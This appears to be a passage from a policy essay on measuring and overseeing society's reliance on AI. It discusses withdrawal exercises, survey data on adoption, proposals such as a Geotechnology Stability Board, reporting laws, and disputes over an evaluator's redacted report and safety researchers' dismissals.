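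Suppose an office settles 1,000 claims a day with AI. On the first day without it, staff settle 400. They settle 50 more each day as they relearn the work, but level off at 800 on the ninth day because the office no longer has enough people. After ten days 3,800 claims are waiting, and the backlog grows by another 200 every day. Regular practice would reduce the drop on the first day, but only more staff could close the remaining gap. A one-day exercise would not have revealed the shortage of staff.

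Such an exercise also makes it easier to set a threshold without a past crisis to learn from, because the threshold can be based on how long people can do without the service. A hospital might have to restore emergency care within minutes, while a planning office could perhaps take a month. An organisation that can't recover in time relies too heavily on AI, regardless of how much of its work AI does.

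To measure its reliance on AI, and not just on one supplier, an organisation has to withdraw every model it uses. Several organisations should do the exercise together, since each may be counting on hiring the same retired caseworkers. Staff who know the date in advance can prepare, so the results will look better than they would in a real failure.

These exercises cost money and could hurt people, so a hospital can't reasonably switch off all its AI for a month. It could instead withdraw AI from one randomly chosen team for a week and rotate the teams. Unplanned outages also provide some evidence at no extra cost, as in the study of ChatGPT outages and share trading.

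A good result can also go out of date. The people who know how to work without AI are mostly those who did so before it arrived, and they will retire. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will soon replace. Some early signs of this appear in hiring. Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions made up a shrinking share of Anthropic's technical hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports that interviewees at 58 companies described few layoffs but less hiring. These companies are all Anthropic customers that use Claude, so they may not be typical. A company that lays nobody off and hires no juniors could pass a withdrawal exercise for years, then start to fail as its experienced staff leave.

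### What the existing figures measure

The US Census Bureau's business survey is probably the best regular source on AI use across a whole economy. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six groups that each answer every 12 weeks for a year. Most financial authorities collect data on AI far less often.

The series already has several breaks, however. The Bureau collected no data during the federal government shutdown of October and November 2025. Until then, it had asked whether businesses used AI to produce goods or services, which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). That November it began asking about AI in any business function, and the measured share jumped. From 19 October 2026, an executive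 order required the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The survey explains that SI was formerly called AI, and the results barely changed, at 24.2 percent in the first survey with the new wording and 25.0 percent in the next.

Other surveys give very different figures. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

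| Who answered | What counted as use | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, September 2023 | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | 3.7% |
| US businesses, late 2025 | Producing goods or services, past two weeks | About 10% |
| US businesses, November 2025 | Any business function, past two weeks | 17.3% |
| US businesses, early October 2026 | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
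| US businesses with 250 or more employees, October 2026 (average of six surveys) | Any business function, past two weeks | 40.7% |
| Executives in four countries, published February 2026 | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |

Part of the difference probably comes from firm size, because the Census Bureau's overall figure counts a three-employee shop as much as a national bank. None of the figures measures how heavily a firm relies on AI. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so most could presumably have gone without it.

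The think tank FAI's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* distinguishes the breadth of AI use, which the biweekly survey measures, from its depth, and recommends measuring depth by how much firms invest in AI. This would be an improvement, but a firm's spending may not reflect how much it relies on AI. A bank may spend millions on an experiment it could abandon at any time, while a small manufacturer depends completely on a cheap subscription that schedules its production.

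Anthropic's Economic Index, last updated on 26 June 2026, tracks how people use Claude in hundreds of occupations and every US state. It separates automation, where people hand a task to the AI, from augmentation, where they work on it together. This distinction is more relevant to the objection to adoption figures, because a shift towards automation could be a sign that people are doing less of the thinking. But a translator who hands over a text may still be able to translate it, and a programmer who works closely with Claude all day may be unable to program without it. The index also covers only one company's product, so a change in who uses Claude could look like a change in how people work.

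The evidence on employment appears to conflict. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 95.7 percent saw no effect, 2.3 percent an increase and 2.0 percent a decrease. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on employment over three years. But the companies that Anthropic interviewed described less hiring. A firm can shrink its workforce without layoffs by not replacing people who leave.

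Both findings could be right. A manager asked how AI changed the firm's total employment may not think of jobs the firm never advertised, and most of the businesses surveyed were not using AI. Economists could look for these missing jobs by comparing employment with its earlier trend, but this assumes that employment would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and 2023, for instance, could have slowed hiring even if AI had no effect.

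Congress has directed the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, including jobs lost, created and displaced. Nine senators from both parties followed up with a letter to the Bureau and two other agencies in spring 2026, according to FAI's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026). Better job figures would help show whether AI is reducing hiring. They would show less about reliance, because a firm that moved all its accountants to supervising AI agents would report no change in employment, even if none of them could still prepare the accounts by hand.

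## Who could run such surveillance and with what powers

Someone would have to order the withdrawal exercises, compare the results and warn governments of bad ones. No institution has that job for the economy as a whole. The best-known proposal for something like it is in *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running another AI company, Inflection AI. They argued that governments should oversee AI much as they oversee global finance, an approach they called technoprudentialism.

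### The Geotechnology Stability Board

A technoprudential authority would try to identify and reduce risks to global stability without stifling innovation. Bremmer and Suleyman proposed at least three institutions. A scientific panel, modelled on the UN's climate panel, would establish the facts. An arms-control arrangement would restrain the United States and China, perhaps by monitoring advanced chips and data centres. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, would coordinate national regulators, try to prevent AI-related crises and respond to any that occurred. It would deal directly with the largest technology companies, as financial authorities do with the largest banks.

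Bremmer and Suleyman wanted the Board to be able to take an extremely dangerous AI model off the internet, or to direct national authorities to do so. In this respect it would be much stronger than the FSB, the body it was modelled on, which has no power to direct anyone. Governments did not give the FSB that power over banks even after a crisis, and they would presumably be no more willing to give it to a new body in an industry where they compete.

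Most of the Board's work would concern sudden events, such as criminals weaponizing a freely available model. Bremmer and Suleyman open with a scenario for 2035 in which AI runs hospitals and airlines, but they do not ask the Board to check whether a hospital could still manage without it. According to Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023), the Board would also assess systemic vulnerabilities. Reliance on AI could be added to these.

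One World Trust, a British charity that works on global governance, responded to the proposal in *Beyond the Paradox*. It liked the idea of the Board but thought that merely responding to events might be inadequate. It also warned that technology companies could gain undue influence, that international bodies have sometimes favoured large economies, and that many treaties are weakly enforced. It suggested considering a world federal government, though that would take longer to set up than the Board.

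Bremmer and Suleyman returned to the subject that December in the IMF's magazine, F&D. *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023) keeps their principles, including precaution and a role for companies, but mentions neither technoprudentialism nor the Board. The article is short, so the omission may mean little.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, worked out a more detailed design. Developers and outside testers would report dangerous findings to a government office, which would pass them to expert groups with plans agreed in advance. Developers would also have to take more precautions, such as independent audits, as their models became more dangerous. One of Mehta's three measures for this is "effective compute-at-risk":

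ECAR = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R range from zero to one, where one represents the most autonomous models for A and the most widely deployed models for R.

Suppose a model has a C of 100, an A of 0.5 and an R of 0.4, so it scores 20. If the reach of every model then doubled, the most widely deployed model would still have an R of 1 and this one 0.4, so its score would stay at 20. The score would therefore hide a general growth in reliance, as would any relative score, such as the Basel Committee's. Mehta considers it an advantage that the scale moves with the industry, and it may be one for comparing models. Mehta's design covers only systems that developers use internally and leaves released products for a later phase.

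### Were the financial bodies above politics?

Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023) asserts that macroprudential governance operates "largely above normal politics and geopolitics" because everyone recognises its importance. Bremmer and Suleyman did not go that far in their original article. GZERO Media's *Can the world learn how to govern artificial intelligence* states Bremmer's argument more modestly, saying that the United States, China and Europe work together in the IMF, the BIS and the FSB despite their conflicts because global finance is too important to break.

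The record before 2008 contradicts the stronger claim. The United States declined a Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) review for years, and the Financial Stability Forum threatened small offshore centres but never the United States, its leading member. Politics has still mattered since then. For example, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) paused its climate policy work while the United States was withdrawing from the subject.

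Rival governments share statistics and write bank rules together, and in 2009 they quickly agreed to enlarge the Financial Stability Forum. But mainland China had no seat on the Forum before the crisis, and governments let it in only after the crash had cost them all a great deal of money. Bremmer and Suleyman observed that the US and Chinese governments both treat AI as a zero-sum contest. A government that sees heavy use of AI as a sign that it is winning has little reason to let foreigners measure the drawbacks.

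### What finance had to build on

The reformers of 2009 could build on existing powers and records. The IMF's founding treaty already obliged nearly every country to accept regular reviews. Banks needed a licence, which a supervisor could restrict, and kept accounts in roughly comparable forms. Most businesses, by contrast, need no licence to use AI. Mehta points out that AI capability also has no counterpart to a balance sheet, in which assets must equal debts plus capital and an auditor can check whether they do.

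Mehta adds that no market continuously reprices an AI developer's risk the way lenders reprice a bank's. The lack of such a market may matter less than it sounds, because market prices implied the least risk shortly before the financial crisis.

Central banks can also act once something has gone wrong, as the Bank of England did for pension funds in 2022. But if the AI systems that settle benefit claims failed across a country, no authority could supply thousands of experienced caseworkers over a weekend. A government could prepare partial substitutes, such as a spare AI model on public computers or a reserve of retired staff who practise every year. Only the retired staff would help if the AI had to be withdrawn.

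Financial officials also shared a fear of crashes, which gave them a reason to meet and exchange information even if it did not make them act before 2008. Officials monitoring reliance on AI would have no comparable memory of a society that lost the ability to do its own work.

Supporters of AI surveillance can reply that most macroprudential powers did not exist before 2008 either. The IMF could not require an FSAP, no international rule provided for a countercyclical buffer, and the Bank of England could only issue warnings. By 2013, governments had granted such powers.

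Governments have granted such powers before, which is a good answer to the claim that they are impossible. But they did so after a very expensive crisis had shown the need for them, and slowly growing reliance on AI may never produce such a crisis. They also added the powers to treaties and licences that were already decades old. The precedent therefore supports collecting data, which needs only an ordinary statistics law, more strongly than it supports restricting how organisations use AI.

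### What current law requires

American states and the European Union have begun to require reports from large AI developers. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the rules in New York and California, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) covers the Illinois law, and Mehta summarises the European duties.

| Law | Applies from | What large developers must do | Data on how far users depend on AI |
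|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | None |
| EU AI Act | August 2025 for general-purpose models | Document their models and, for those with systemic risk, test them and report serious incidents | Number of users only |

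The EU law comes closest, because it lets the European Commission consider a general-purpose model's number of registered users when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has a wide reach once it has 10,000 business users in the EU, but these user counts measure only adoption.

None of the four laws requires data on how far users depend on AI. Lawmakers were mainly worried about dangerous models, so they required information from developers. A law about reliance would also have to require data from users, including hospitals, ministries and payroll companies. The closest existing rule is the EU's requirement that financial firms keep a register of their technology suppliers, which does not extend to other industries.

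### A report with most of the evidence removed

Even a monitor with full access may be unable to publish its evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely share its main conclusions, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

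A blog summary, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic without payment. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Readers cannot judge whether the lower or higher figure is more likely, because the redacted evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

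Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a serious case that some information should stay private because publishing it could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. It also gave METR access voluntarily, which is more than most companies have done.

But an earlier report shows why it matters who controls the wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated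 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Some of the doubts were thus in a version that the public could not read, whereas IMF staff before 2008 put theirs deep in reports that officials seldom finished.

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. Pip White (2026) refused for the company on 4 December, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

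Parliamentary committees do not normally see confidential bank records either, but a bank supervisor sees them by right, and a bank cannot choose which of its figures the supervisor passes on to other authorities. METR was studying the speed of research, not customers' reliance, but the same difficulty would arise in studying reliance, because developers hold some of the best records of who uses their models and for what.

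### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The company announced this on 9 October, saying an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

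Outsiders cannot settle this dispute from what both sides have published. The three also wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety, which could happen even if the company's account is entirely correct. At the IMF, the belief that dissent might ruin their careers was enough to discourage staff from speaking up, even without proof.

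An official monitor could reduce this problem by stating in advance what employees may tell it, so that they don't have to guess whether they are required to share something or forbidden to. California already protects whistleblowers at large AI developers, but most people who know about reliance on AI work elsewhere. One might be a hospital employee who realises that nobody on the ward can still draw up the rota by hand.

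### Three designs

The IMF or the OECD could add reliance on AI to their existing country reviews, governments could create a new international board, or each country could give a national office the power to demand data. The table compares these designs in light of what went wrong in finance.

| Requirement | IMF or OECD country reviews | New international board | National office |
|---|---|---|---|
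| Access to data | Only what governments supply | Only what members supply | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| Equal candour towards powerful countries | Poor record at the IMF | Poor record at the Forum | Must criticise its own government |
| Protection of dissent | Depends on internal rules | Weak if members must agree on every text | A law can guarantee it |
| One body responsible for the whole | Possible, but reviews go country by country | Yes | Only within one country |
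| Duty to answer warnings | None at present | Members could agree to comply or explain | A law can require a written answer |

Country reviews would be the cheapest option, since IMF economists already visit nearly every government, including those of the United States and China, which is not an OECD member. But the IMF's treaty lets members withhold information detailed enough to disclose the affairs of individual companies. IMF staff would also find it hardest to speak plainly to the two countries that lead in AI. They could make it harder to soften their findings by asking every country the same questions and publishing the answers side by side, including any left blank.

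An international board could find dangers that no single country sees, such as ten governments all planning to fall back on the same supplier. But it would have trouble getting started. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) lists politicisation among the main challenges for an expert commission, and persuading states to take part among those for a regulatory agency. A Geotechnology Stability Board would probably face both. Without national statistics, its members would also have only impressions to exchange, much as the Forum's members did.

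Britain's G20 presidency may soon offer an occasion to propose such a board. The G20 created the FSB, and Britain has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda for its presidency, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). But the answer concerns advanced models and does not mention reliance. The FSB is also turning its attention to advanced models. PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability* reports that its head has urged regulators to make their safe release a priority.

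Of the three, only a national office could get the data directly. Many statistical agencies can already require firms to answer surveys, and a new law could also require essential services to run withdrawal exercises. But a national office would find it harder to be candid, because its own government may be a heavy user of AI and proud of its AI companies. An audit office that reports to the legislature is therefore a better model than a unit in a ministry. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), for instance, criticised the Federal Reserve's supervisors over Silicon Valley Bank, and American agencies must tell Congress in writing what they have done about the GAO's recommendations.

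A national office would still miss reliance abroad, much as the credit gap missed the German and Swiss banks' American losses. A country that uses little AI could depend on a foreign payment company that cannot work without it. Both international designs could help, but they would need national figures, so national offices would have to come first. Those offices could make later comparison much easier by agreeing on common questions at the start.

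Any of these bodies could protect internal dissent without much effort. In 2006 the IMF published a reassuring conclusion about financial innovation that most of its internal reviewers rejected. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, publishes dissents like Barr's on stress tests. A monitor could likewise publish its reviewers' main objections alongside its replies.

### The case against a new body

The people who understand AI best often work for AI companies, so an oversight body would recruit from those companies and lose staff to them. Bremmer and Suleyman warned of regulatory capture but still wanted companies to help make the rules. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, said Matt Clifford planned to remain chair of ARIA, a British public research funder, while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called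 this a clear conflict of interest and asked what safeguards the government had put in place.

Mehta recommends waiting periods before officials can join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, and enough in-house expertise to check what companies claim. These are sensible, but only in-house expertise would do much to prevent the kind of deference that the IMF's staff showed the Federal Reserve. They deferred because they admired the Fed and assumed it knew better, not because they hoped for jobs there.

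The work involved would depend mostly on how many organisations had to report. If 50,000 organisations each spent 40 hours a year on reporting, they would use 2 million hours, the work of about 1,100 full-time employees, not counting any withdrawal exercises. If the law covered only the 2,000 organisations whose failure would quickly harm other people, reporting would take the work of about 44 full-time employees. Large companies can handle this work more easily, so a broad requirement could also help them against smaller competitors. These figures are invented, but they suggest starting with essential services.

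A register of hospitals and power companies that cannot operate without a particular AI system would be very useful to anyone who wanted to attack them. Mehta also worries that a government could use its oversight powers to coerce companies or punish those out of political favour. Keeping detailed records confidential would help protect against attackers, but would also make the monitor and the government harder to check.

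Perhaps the most serious objection is that official figures might falsely reassure people. Mehta concedes that ratios and buffers borrowed from finance could look rigorous without the conditions that make these tools work, and answers that pilot exercises should test the measures first. Iceland's banks passed their official stress test a few months before they collapsed. Similarly, a hospital that passed a one-day exercise could feel reassured and stop training people to work without AI.

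To limit abuse, Mehta proposes that oversight powers expire unless the legislature renews them. This is a reasonable safeguard against a hostile government, but it works poorly for a slow danger, because the office would keep coming up for renewal after several years in which little had happened.
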